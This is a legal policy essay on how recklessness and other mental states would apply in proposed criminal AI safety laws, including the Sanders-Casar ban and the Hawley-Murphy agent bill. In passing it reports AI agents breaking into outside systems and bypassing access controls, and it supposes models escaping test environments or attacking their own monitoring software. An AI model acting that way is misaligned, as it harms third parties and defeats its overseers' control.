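The permit system might have worked as a partial ban anyway, because the agency could consider an applicant's resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out the safety plan when it scored an application. An official could have used this to refuse a company run by someone with a record of violations. Mowshowitz disliked the provision for that reason and thought a hostile administration might use it against Elon Musk. A formal ban would at least come with a stated reason and a fixed term. It would also still apply to an engineer who changed employers,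 whereas a low reputation score affects only the company that applies.

### Perjury under SB 1047

California came close to attaching a criminal penalty to AI safety rules in 2024. The original version of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, would have required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying with its safety duties. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person wilfully stated something they knew to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers wouldn't have been enough.

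Critics nevertheless warned founders that they could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their models. Wiener said they had misread the bill, but in August 2024 the legislature removed the criminal penalty, leaving only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. By the time they introduced it on 23 September, they were describing the banned technology differently.

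The early summary covered systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* from MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The sponsors' later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A prosecutor could have argued that the earlier wording already covered some models on the market, but the later wording makes that argument harder.

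The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. These duties may matter more in court than the ban on superintelligence, because it is much easier to prove that a company trained an advanced model during a pause, or released one without approval, than that a model exceeds human performance across most domains.

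The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that any person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the act's pauses and prohibitions could face prison. The summary doesn't specify a required mental state, such as recklessness. Tom's Guide uses the word "recklessly" in reporting that certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could face 20 years in prison.

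The words "attempt" and "recklessly" are hard to combine, because attempting a crime ordinarily means intending to commit it. A court could apply them to different elements of the offense, requiring that the person intended to train or deploy a system and was reckless about whether it was a prohibited system.

A recklessness standard would make it easier to prosecute people for building superintelligence. Developers train frontier models deliberately, so prosecutors could usually prove that a defendant intended to train one. But before training ends, even the engineers may not know how capable the model will be. If the offence required knowledge, almost any defendant could truthfully say that she hadn't been certain the model would be superintelligent. Under a recklessness standard, the prosecution would need to prove only that she was aware of a serious risk of building superintelligence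 and went ahead. The most obvious evidence would be internal forecasts of the model's abilities.

People who want to obey the law would face uncertainty because researchers disagree about what counts as a cognitive domain and how to measure human performance in one. A 20-year sentence would depend on the answer. A fixed limit on computing power would be cruder but would let developers know in advance whether a project was legal. The pause could provide the same clarity if the final law defined "advanced AI" by a measurable threshold.

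If the final text keeps the limit to decision-makers, that limit would protect junior staff who carry out orders. It might also protect an employee who secretly trains a prohibited system against the company's instructions, because he is neither a decision-maker nor unaffiliated.

The sponsors justify the 20-year maximum sentence by comparing it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a person who builds a nuclear weapon knows what it is, while the bill would apply the same maximum to someone who misjudged how capable a model would be. Judges could give that person a shorter sentence.

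Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Sanders's office also argued that the companies had promised to pause if their systems became unsafe and hadn't done so in any meaningful way. These are stronger arguments for stopping development than for enforcing the stop with prison rather than licences, inspections or control of computing hardware.

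### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy's bill is much narrower and covers only hacking. It responds to a gap that the July attack on Hugging Face exposed in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which generally requires proof that a person intended the unauthorised access. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as the gap between "nobody meant to" and "real damage was done".

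The bill has one rule for operators, who run AI agents, and another for developers, who build them. MeriTalk reports that it would apply provisions of the hacking act to operators who "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". This is the reporter's summary, not statutory language, but if the bill follows it, "knowingly" applies to the operator's running of the agent and "recklessly" to the way the agent causes damage or loss.

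The bill's "knowingly" requirement applies to running the agent, which would be easy to prove because people who start an agent almost always know they have done so. The operator wouldn't need to know that the agent had entered anyone's computer. This requirement would replace intentional access, the most difficult element of the present offence to prove.

"Recklessly" applies to causing the damage or loss, but the sentence leaves unclear who has to be reckless. Grammatically it is the AI agent, but courts have no way to decide whether software consciously disregarded a risk, so the better reading is that the operator must be reckless. Hawley's own description supports this reading. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

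Suppose an accountant tells an agent to collect invoices from her firm's suppliers, and the agent uses a password left exposed online to enter a supplier's server. She ran the agent knowingly, but if she had no reason to expect the break-in, she wasn't reckless and would be innocent. If the agent had done the same thing the week before and she had just restarted it, a prosecutor would have a strong case. The definition of "loss" would help the prosecutor, because the hacking act already includes the victim's costs of responding to an intrusion. The supplier could therefore have suffered a loss even if the agent only looked at its files.

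Developers would face a stricter rule. MeriTalk reports that they would be criminally and civilly liable for leaving out reasonable safeguards if they "knew, or had reason to know", that an agent was able to hack. The quoted words apply only to what the agent can do, so developers could be liable even if they hadn't foreseen a particular attack or realised that the safeguards were inadequate.

"Reason to know" is the language of negligence, since a person can have reason to know something without knowing it. "Reasonable safeguards" is also an objective test, so a developer who sincerely believed the precautions were good enough could still fail it. Unless the final text adds another mental-state requirement, prosecutors could convict a developer who never consciously disregarded any risk.

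Hawley had described a more demanding standard in his article a few days earlier. He said that prosecutors could charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. He also spoke of agents that companies design "in a reckless fashion". Knowledge or recklessness would cover a company that ignored its own test results, while "reason to know" could also cover one that should have run better tests.

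For the leading developers, the difference may be small in practice. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' activities, which included bypassing access controls and injecting commands into databases. After those notices, a frontier developer could hardly claim that it didn't know agents could hack. The main question at trial would be whether the safeguards were reasonable. The phrase "reason to know" would matter much more to a small company that adapts someone else's model and never tests it for hacking.

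A reasonable safeguard is hard to define. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, said that agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If a monitor missed an attack, a jury would have to decide whether relying on it had been reasonable. Without agreed technical standards, the developer wouldn't know the answer until the verdict. A regulator could publish a list of required safeguards, and a statute could then protect developers who followed it.

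Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". That depends on whether "developer" includes the people who run the company. The existing hacking act applies to individuals as well as companies, but a chief executive doesn't normally build or start an agent. Unless the bill names executives or specifies when they are responsible for the company's safeguards, the engineers who configured those safeguards may be most at risk of prosecution.

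### The arguments over Hawley and Murphy's bill

Hawley mainly argues that AI agents are products. If a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, he says, the people who made it should be responsible. His principle is "if you break it, you pay for it", and he expects companies to take more care over training once they know they are liable. He also thinks it is inconsistent for executives to warn that their technology may be out of control but accept no responsibility for the harm it causes.

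This is a good argument for damages. Manufacturers of defective cars pay for the injuries, often without any proof of fault, but their executives rarely go to prison. To justify prison, the sponsors must also argue that money alone won't change behaviour at companies this rich, or that some failures of care deserve moral condemnation. Murphy's remark about prison implies the first. Hawley has moved in that direction from the 2025 evaluation bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, which relied on daily fines.

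At the hearing, Blumenthal argued instead against voluntary commitments. He dismissed a "morally binding" safety pledge that the White House had promoted, because a company could choose to stop being morally bound. His objection supports enforceable rules of every kind, including civil ones.

An opinion article on the conservative site RedState, *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), opposes the proposal. It says that the people who commit a hack should be liable for it, and likens the proposal to making a carmaker pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. Its example is a group of hackers in China who impersonated Trump administration officials.

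The comparison fits that group well because its members chose their targets, but it fits the Hugging Face attack badly because no criminal was directing the AI. A closer comparison would be a car that drove itself out of the factory and into a bank while its maker was testing it. The objection has some force against the developer rule, which might, depending on its wording, cover a company whose customer deliberately used an agent to commit crimes. The drafters could address this by excluding harm that a customer caused on purpose, unless the developer knowingly helped.

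RedState argues that heavy liability would slow American developers while China catches up. Republican senators including Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China at the hearing, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation on similar grounds. Safeguards take time and money whichever law requires them, so this is mainly an argument against strict rules. A separate worry is that the threat of prison might lead cautious engineers to leave the field or refuse to work on agents.

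Some lawyers have a narrower concern. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus on 13 October, where participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They added that responsibility is harder to trace when several parties have modified an open model. The Hawley-Murphy bill largely avoids the first problem because it does not require intent, but its supporters then have to justify giving careless developers a criminal record.

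One argument against a new crime is that civil law can deal with carelessness. Two civil cases are testing this. Florida's Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without approved safeguards. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which allows civil claims. If the courts grant strong orders in these cases, a new crime will seem less necessary. If OpenAI wins because nobody intended the intrusions, Hawley and Murphy will have a stronger argument for one.

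Companies are trying to shift the risk by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine who pays a civil judgment, but it can't transfer criminal guilt. A developer that left out reasonable safeguards could still be prosecuted, and so could a reckless customer.

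### Other bills with criminal penalties

Hawley's GUARD Act shows that senators of both parties will support criminal penalties for AI companies when the harm is specific and the victims are children. It would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). As introduced in 2025, it set fines of up to $100,000 per offence and no prison term. It does not address frontier safety rules, but it has advanced further in Congress than either of the 2026 bills that would imprison people.

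In another 2025 bill, Hawley proposed to prohibit trade in AI technology with China. Its criminal clause covers anyone who "willfully" violates the prohibition. CoinGeek, a technology news site, says the maximum penalty under the export-control law that the bill invokes is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The site suggested that downloading the Chinese model DeepSeek could in theory lead to a long sentence, but said experts thought this unlikely. The maximum is the same as in the Sanders-Casar bill, but someone who carelessly let Chinese engineers copy a model's weights wouldn't be guilty, because the clause requires wilfulness.

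New York legislators have twice proposed licensing for high-risk AI systems, in *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) and *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025). Each bill's title lists the state's criminal procedure law and technology law among the laws it would amend. New York instead passed the RAISE Act, which has no licences or prison terms. The nearest parallel outside the United States is an offence that Italy's parliament has authorised the government to write.

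### Where the 2026 bills stand

Neither 2026 bill has passed. The Associated Press considered the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Hawley-Murphy bill has a sponsor from each party, but Hawley is at odds with the White House and many Republican colleagues. Dickinson Wright says that bill was announced on 1 October, and on 9 November the firm was still describing what would happen "if it passes". Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

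The bills would also apply to very different people. For example, an executive might release a model before finishing its tests related to biological weapons. Under the 2024 model bill, she would face 10 to 25 years in prison if the tests were a permit condition and she knew they were incomplete. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, her guilt would depend on whether the release broke the pause, the ban or the approval requirement. The Hawley-Murphy bill wouldn't apply to her, because no agent hacked anyone.

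| Proposal and conduct | Person covered | Mental state | Maximum sentence | Employment ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024 model bill:** defying an emergency order | Anyone with power to comply | Defiance of the order | 25 years | None described |
| **2024 model bill:** training after a refusal | Refused applicants | Defiance of the refusal | 25 years | None described |
| **2024 model bill:** violating permit conditions, or lying in an application | Permit holders and applicants | Knowledge | 25 years | None described |
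| **2024 model bill:** using or improving a frontier model without a permit | Anyone | None named in Mowshowitz's account | 1 year | None described |
| **2024 model bill:** failing to meet a requirement | Anyone bound by it | Recklessness | 1 year | None described |
| **2024 model bill:** submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Applicants | Knowledge | 1 year | None described |
| **2024 model bill:** sabotaging a benchmark score | Anyone | Intention | 1 year | None described |
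| **SB 1047 before amendment:** false certification | The person certifying | Knowledge that the statement is false | 4 years, for perjury | None |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** violating the ban or the pause | Certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals | Recklessness, according to Tom's Guide | 20 years | None described for individuals; companies face dissolution |
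| **AI Agent Accountability Act:** running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Operators | Knowledge of running the agent; recklessness about the damage or loss | Probably set by the hacking act, now 5 years for a first offence of recklessly causing damage; Hawley wants higher penalties | None described |
| **AI Agent Accountability Act:** omitting reasonable safeguards | Developers | Knowledge of the agent's hacking capabilities, or reason to know of them | Probably set by the hacking act, with higher penalties | None described |

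## What counts as recklessness, and how would it be proved?

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation.

### The parts of the test

The defendant must have been aware of the risk, although courts have not always required this. In England, two boys lit some newspapers outside a Co-op shop and threw them under a wheelie bin, assuming that the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage, according to e-lawresources' *R v G & R*. Under the law at the time, a court could convict the boys for overlooking a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. In 2003 the House of Lords quashed the convictions, holding that it was "neither moral nor just" to convict people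 because someone else would have seen the danger, according to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*.

Since then, the English test has been simpler than the American one. A person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. The prosecution does not have to prove that the risk was "substantial" or that taking it was a "gross deviation". In a later appeal, published by The National Archives, a defendant's lawyer argued that the risk had to be "obvious and significant", but English courts have not added that requirement. The same AI offence could therefore cover more people in London than in New York. In England, an engineer who foresaw a very small danger could be guilty if she had a poor reason for taking the risk.

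A person can take even a grave risk without being reckless if the purpose is good enough. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Model Penal Code's chief drafter, in which a surgeon performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, reasonably thinking that the patient has no safer chance. AI developers' best justification would probably be testing, since it is hard to find out whether a model can hack without letting it try. Wanting to launch before a competitor would be a much weaker one. Even testing differs from the surgery, though, because the patient stands to gain from the operation and has normally agreed to it, whereas a hospital has not agreed to let an escaped AI agent into its network.

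The "gross deviation" requirement excludes ordinary carelessness. The Reporter admitted that any wording of this test is circular, because the jury must ultimately decide whether to condemn the conduct. Jurors consider the defendant's situation but, according to the Hawaii commentary, make no allowance for temperament. An executive's unusual optimism therefore doesn't change the standard she is judged by, although it may affect whether she was aware of the risk at all.

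An engineer could also point to common practice. If every developer let test models download software from the internet, she could argue that doing the same was not far from normal conduct. A binding safety rule would weaken her argument, because the Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, who would follow the rule. But breaking the rule would not by itself prove a gross deviation, since some breaches are trivial.

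### How blameworthy is recklessness?

The US Supreme Court has recently decided two cases about the legal consequences of recklessness. *Borden v. United States* (2021) concerned a law that sets a 15-year minimum sentence for people who possess a gun illegally after three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One of Borden's earlier convictions was for reckless assault. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* explains that the Court held that a reckless offence doesn't count as a violent felony under that law, because it need not involve actively using force against another person. Justice Kagan wrote for only four of the nine justices, including herself. Justice Thomas supplied the fifth vote on different grounds, reading "use of physical force" as limited to intentional acts designed to cause harm, according to SCOTUSblog.

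*Borden* interprets one statute, and Congress can still punish recklessness heavily if it says so. But the case may lead judges to look for clear wording before they impose a very long sentence for a reckless act, which matters for a bill with a 20-year maximum.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) is more helpful to prosecutors. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including some about her dying. Colorado convicted him by proving only that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Court set that judgment aside because the First Amendment requires some proof that the speaker understood that others might find his words threatening, but it held that recklessness is enough. Justice Kagan wrote that reckless people "have done more than make a bad mistake" because they have consciously accepted a substantial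 risk of serious harm. She added that requiring purpose or knowledge would make the state's case harder to prove, because prosecutors usually have no direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking.

*Counterman* is about speech, so it doesn't settle what mental state a crime of releasing or testing a model must require. It is more relevant to laws against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If legislators made it a crime to carelessly make such statements, honest researchers might stop publishing their doubts, the kind of self-censorship that worried the Court. But the Court noted that commercial speech is less easily deterred, so a company's marketing claims may get less protection than a scientist's blog post.

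### Deliberate ignorance and wilfulness

A manager who suspects bad news and arranges not to hear it may be more than reckless. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the leading American case and a civil one, a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent infringement without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. Its test requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Courts have since applied this test in criminal cases.

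The Model Penal Code is less demanding. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it doesn't exist, even if she did nothing to avoid finding out. Suppose a manager thinks that a model has probably failed its safety tests and leaves the results unopened. Under the Code, she counts as knowing that it failed. Under *Global-Tech*, her lawyer could argue that leaving an email unread is not a deliberate action. A message telling staff to stop sending her results would give a prosecutor a much stronger case. If she thought the chance of failure was only one in five, she wouldn't meet either test, though she could still be reckless.

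Drafters of an AI offence should define the word "wilfully" or avoid it. Under the Model Penal Code it normally means only "knowingly". In federal criminal cases it usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, and in tax cases the defendant must know of the specific legal duty. In some civil statutes it includes recklessness. If a law banned "wilfully" breaking safety rules, an engineer who had never heard of the rules could therefore be liable or not, depending on which line of cases the court followed.

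### One engineer, five states of mind

Suppose a safety rule forbids connecting a model to the internet while its developer is testing whether it can hack. An engineer opens a connection on the test machine to install a software package, and the model can now reach the internet. Her actions are the same in every row of this table, and only her state of mind changes.

| What was in her mind | Knowledge offence | Recklessness offence | Negligence offence | Strict liability |
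|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the model to get online, to see what it would do | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She wanted only the package, but knew that the model could use the connection | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She suspected that the model could use it, and didn't spend an hour checking | Not guilty | Guilty, if the risk was substantial and unjustified and ignoring it was a gross deviation | Guilty on the same conditions | Guilty |
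| The possibility never occurred to her | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if overlooking it was a gross deviation | Guilty |
| A colleague convincingly told her that the connection led only to a simulated internet | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

The engineer who had a suspicion is the difficult case. Nearly everyone who works with complicated software suspects that something might go wrong, and the law doesn't treat them all as criminals. The risk she took may not have been substantial if a separate firewall had blocked such connections every time before, but it almost certainly was if the same shortcut had let a model out the previous month.

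The Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care even for negligence, so an engineer who never considered the risk would not commit a crime through an ordinary slip at the end of a long shift. Its drafters said negligence should not generally be enough for criminal liability, but they wanted to keep it available for some offences. Their reason, which the Hawaii State Legislature reproduces, was that the threat of conviction gives people an extra motive to think before acting.

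The misled engineer's case is the strongest argument against strict liability here, because she asked the right question and got a false answer. Her position resembles that of Anthropic's testers, if they honestly shared the misunderstanding that left their environments unsealed in 2026. But if she doubted her colleague's answer, a jury would have to decide whether she was reckless to trust him.

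### Reckless about the harm, or about the rule?

The table covers her state of mind about breaking the rule, but not what she thought the model would do once it was online. A law that punishes anyone who "recklessly violates a safety rule" doesn't specify which of these matters.

Suppose an engineer knows she is breaking a safety rule but has good reason to think the model is too weak to hurt anyone. She is not reckless about harm, so only an offence based on the breach would cover her. Another engineer follows every rule, but she has seen the model attack its own monitoring software, which no rule addresses, and she suspects it will attack outside systems if she continues. If she continues anyway, she is reckless about harm without breaking any rule, and only an offence based on the danger would cover her. If prosecutors had to prove both the breach and recklessness about the danger, neither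 engineer would be guilty.

Criminal codes already contain the terms needed to define recklessness in AI safety offences. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025) applies recklessness both to results, which the conduct brings about, and to circumstances, which are facts that exist at the time. A power cut at a hospital is a result, while a model being under test or having a permit that requires isolation is a circumstance. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* goes further and gives each its own definition. If a drafter uses "recklessly" only once, at the start of an offence, it may cover more elements than intended, because the Model Penal Code applies a stated mental state to every material element of an offence unless the statute plainly shows a different purpose.

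The word "violates" raises another problem, because an engineer may know every relevant fact and still not know that a rule forbids what she is doing. Under the Code this is normally no defence, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove any mental state about the law itself unless the definition of the offence requires it. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *United States v. International Minerals* (1971), where a company had shipped sulphuric acid without the required description on its papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations. The Court held that the company could be convicted only if it knew what it was shipping, but that it didn't have to know about the regulation, since anyone who handles dangerous acid should expect rules. Prosecutors would make the same argument about frontier models. The argument is fair for the core rules on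 testing and security, but weak for details that an agency can change at short notice.

If an offence does require recklessness about the rule, ambiguity in the rule becomes a defence. A 2023 Supreme Court decision on false billing, *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*, limits that defence. Pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programmes argued that their reading of an unclear pricing rule was reasonable, whether or not they had believed it at the time. The Court held that the test was what they had actually believed. The case was civil, but its reasoning would suit an AI prosecution well. A developer's lawyers might find an innocent meaning for a vague commitment in its safety framework, but that would help little if staff had written to each other before the launch that they were breaking the commitment.

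Two offences would probably work best. The first would carry a modest maximum sentence and cover people who are at least reckless about breaking a specified rule. The second would carry a long sentence and also require that the person was aware of a substantial risk of serious harm. The Sanders-Casar and Hawley-Murphy bills, as reported, don't clearly separate the two.

### How unlikely can a "substantial" risk be?

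Catastrophic risks are often improbable, which creates a difficulty that rarely arises in ordinary manslaughter cases. Suppose one release has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The second disaster is 1,000 times less likely, but its expected death toll (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths) is ten times as high, at 1 compared with 0.1.

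If "substantial" refers to likelihood alone, the first risk is far more serious and the second may not count at all. Two lower courts in Colorado read the word in roughly this way when they threw out a reckless manslaughter charge against a skier named Hall, who had collided with another skier and killed him. They reasoned that skiing as he did was not "likely" to cause a death. If likely means more likely than not, neither of the two releases would qualify. In Victoria, recklessly causing serious injury requires foresight that the injury is probable, a rule that Australia's High Court left in place in 2021. Tasmania refers instead to a "possible consequence", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*.

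Colorado's supreme court reversed the lower courts, holding that judges must weigh the likelihood of the result together with the magnitude of the harm (Colorado Judicial Branch summary, 2024). On that reading, a small chance of a very large disaster can be a substantial risk, and a jury could consider the second release as bad as the first or worse. The Model Penal Code gives this reading some support because it refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk.

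The case doesn't settle the matter for AI. Hall's collision killed one man, so the court had no reason to decide whether a risk of 10,000 deaths is more substantial than an equally likely risk of one. Manslaughter laws make the problem worse. New Jersey Courts' jury instruction *Reckless Manslaughter* refers to a substantial risk "that death will result". For the second release that risk is 1 in 10,000, however many people would die. A prosecutor would reply that jurors can take the number of potential victims into account when they consider the nature of the risk and how far the defendant fell below proper conduct. This seems the better view, but a defendant facing a long sentence would ask the court to resolve the doubt in her favour.

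There is also good reason to be wary of basing convictions on expected deaths, because nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer measures the risk of road deaths. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the expected toll could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 deaths, which could be lower or higher than the toll expected from the first release. But the risk from ignoring small probabilities accumulates. A developer that takes the second gamble 100 times has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of causing the disaster at least once, although each decision looks safe on its own.

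To avoid leaving this question to a trial judge, legislators could provide that a low probability of harm may still be a substantial risk if the harm is on the scale of SB 53's "catastrophic risk". They could also forbid specific dangerous acts, so that the regulator assesses the risk in advance and the jury doesn't have to.

### Proving what someone knew

Test results are the most useful evidence, but only against people who saw them. A report showing that a model escaped its test environment in 8 out of 50 runs is strong evidence against a manager who replied to it, and much weaker evidence against one who was among 400 people on the mailing list that received it. To show that a defendant saw the results, prosecutors would look for access records, signed approvals and comments on drafts. An honestly run test that found no problems would be just as useful to the defence.

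Specific warnings matter more than general knowledge. The New York Appellate Digest's *Recklessness Demonstrated In Operation of Vehicle* (2013) reports that New York's highest court upheld a reckless manslaughter conviction against a driver who hit another car head on. He was deliberately speeding, at 134 mph, in an area where he knew there was a sharp turn, so he knew more than the general fact that speeding kills people. Repeated warnings likewise gave Marjorie Knoller specific knowledge of the danger her dogs posed. In an AI case, the equivalent would be an email telling the executive that this model, on this server, could reach the internet.

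Internal messages can show that someone was aware of a risk that formal records don't mention. A remark such as "let's hope it doesn't do that again" might be stronger evidence than a 60-page risk assessment, because it reveals both the earlier event and the decision to carry on. But jurors can misread such messages. Engineers joke about disasters, and a cautious researcher who writes down every possible failure creates more apparent evidence of awareness than a colleague who writes nothing. The date of a message and the response to it also matter, since a warning that led to two weeks of repairs is evidence of care.

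Several leaders of AI companies have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and a prosecutor could generally use a defendant's own words against her. But a statement that advanced AI might one day kill millions of people doesn't show that she expected a particular release to hurt anyone. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, raise the underlying question of whether the law requires a person to foresee the particular chain of events or only a general danger.

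A workable standard would require proof that the executive foresaw the type of harm, such as an agent breaking into outside computers, but not which company it would attack or how. If she had to foresee the exact chain of events, AI developers would nearly always escape liability, since modern systems often fail in ways that nobody predicted. Awareness of a general danger would be too low a bar, because nearly everyone in the industry already has it. The executive's public statements are most useful as evidence when they are specific, or when they contradict a later claim that she never thought of the danger.

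Expert disagreement would be the main defence in many trials. An executive could deny that she was aware of the risk by saying that she read both sides and sincerely believed the scientists who saw no danger. If the jury believes her, she was not reckless, even if her belief was foolish, though she may have been negligent. The continental legal systems that Giannini and Kwik discuss also struggle to classify such a person. They distinguish someone who accepts that harm may occur from someone who unreasonably tells herself that everything will be all right, and they treat the second as negligent.

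Often, though, disagreement among experts makes a person aware of the risk. Someone who knows that half of the experts consider a release dangerous can hardly claim she saw no risk. She can argue that she thought it was small, or that respectable scientists would have done the same, which bears on whether her conduct was a gross deviation. That argument is stronger if she consulted the pessimists before the launch and acted on some of their advice, and very weak if she looked for a friendly expert afterwards.

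Even good evidence of danger may not persuade a jury that the defendant recognised it. At Hall's trial, jurors acquitted him of reckless manslaughter but convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, according to the Colorado Court of Appeals (2002). A legislature that creates only a recklessness offence should expect some defendants in his position to go free. Adding a negligence offence would give juries a compromise, but it would also criminalise people who didn't recognise the danger.

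### Offences that require no harm

Manslaughter requires a death, and the prosecutor must show that the defendant caused it. With AI this could take a long argument, because an agent's choices, a hospital's outdated software and a doctor's response may all come between the engineer's connection and a patient's death. Liability also depends heavily on luck, because two engineers can take the same risk and only one of them hurts somebody.

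Endangerment offences avoid both problems by punishing the creation of the risk. The Model Penal Code has a general offence of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury, but it is only a misdemeanour. Under the Massachusetts courts' jury instruction *Operating Recklessly* (2024), for example, a person can be guilty of reckless driving even if there was no accident and nobody else was near. The instruction also covers a driver who "should have known" of the danger, so what Massachusetts calls recklessness here includes some of what the Code calls negligence. An AI statute that used the word "reckless" without defining it could be given either meaning.

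A defendant can be reckless without wanting anything bad to happen. In *Williams v. State* (Justia), a Maryland court described the mental state for reckless endangerment as "blithely unconcerned" with the consequences. But where the statute follows the Code, the prosecution must still prove that the defendant was aware of the risk. In 2016, the Washington Supreme Court restored the conviction of a driver named Rich only after finding enough evidence that she knew of the substantial risk to her passenger and disregarded it.

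The hardest part to prove for AI may be who was in danger. In *People v. Griego*, the Colorado Supreme Court held that the evidence did not support convictions for attempted reckless manslaughter and attempted assault, because the law required a risk to an actual, discernible person. A risk to the public at large was not enough, since the offences would otherwise have no clear limit. An unsafe model released to millions of users creates that kind of general risk. The catastrophe offence in states such as Pennsylvania is better worded for these cases, and a new AI offence could state that danger to members of the public is sufficient.

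Unlike a car crash, an AI test can be repeated, so investigators could prove that a danger existed even if no harm occurred. They could put a copy of the model into a sealed replica of the original test and run it a thousand times. If the model attacked outside systems in 200 runs, the risk was real. But the result would not show what the engineer knew on the day, and it would be unreliable if the developer had since changed the model or deleted the original setup.

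An offence of breaking a safety rule is even easier to prove, because the prosecutor need not show that anyone was in danger, but it also allows people to be prosecuted for harmless mistakes. One merit of requiring actual harm is that it confirms the risk was more than a prosecutor's theory. Without that requirement, the rules have to be good enough to separate dangerous conduct from conduct that isn't dangerous.

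### Open-ended rules and fair notice

The US Constitution doesn't allow a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause covering crimes that involve "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its danger. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, as a recklessness offence does.

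Safety rules with flexible wording can also survive a vagueness challenge. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) concerned a regulation telling drivers of explosive or inflammable cargo to avoid congested roads and tunnels "so far as practicable". A truck carrying a dangerous chemical had exploded in the Holland Tunnel in New York. The company called the regulation too vague, but the Court allowed the prosecution to go ahead, partly because the government had to prove a knowing violation, and someone who takes the tunnel despite knowing of a safer practicable route has fair warning that they are breaking the rule.

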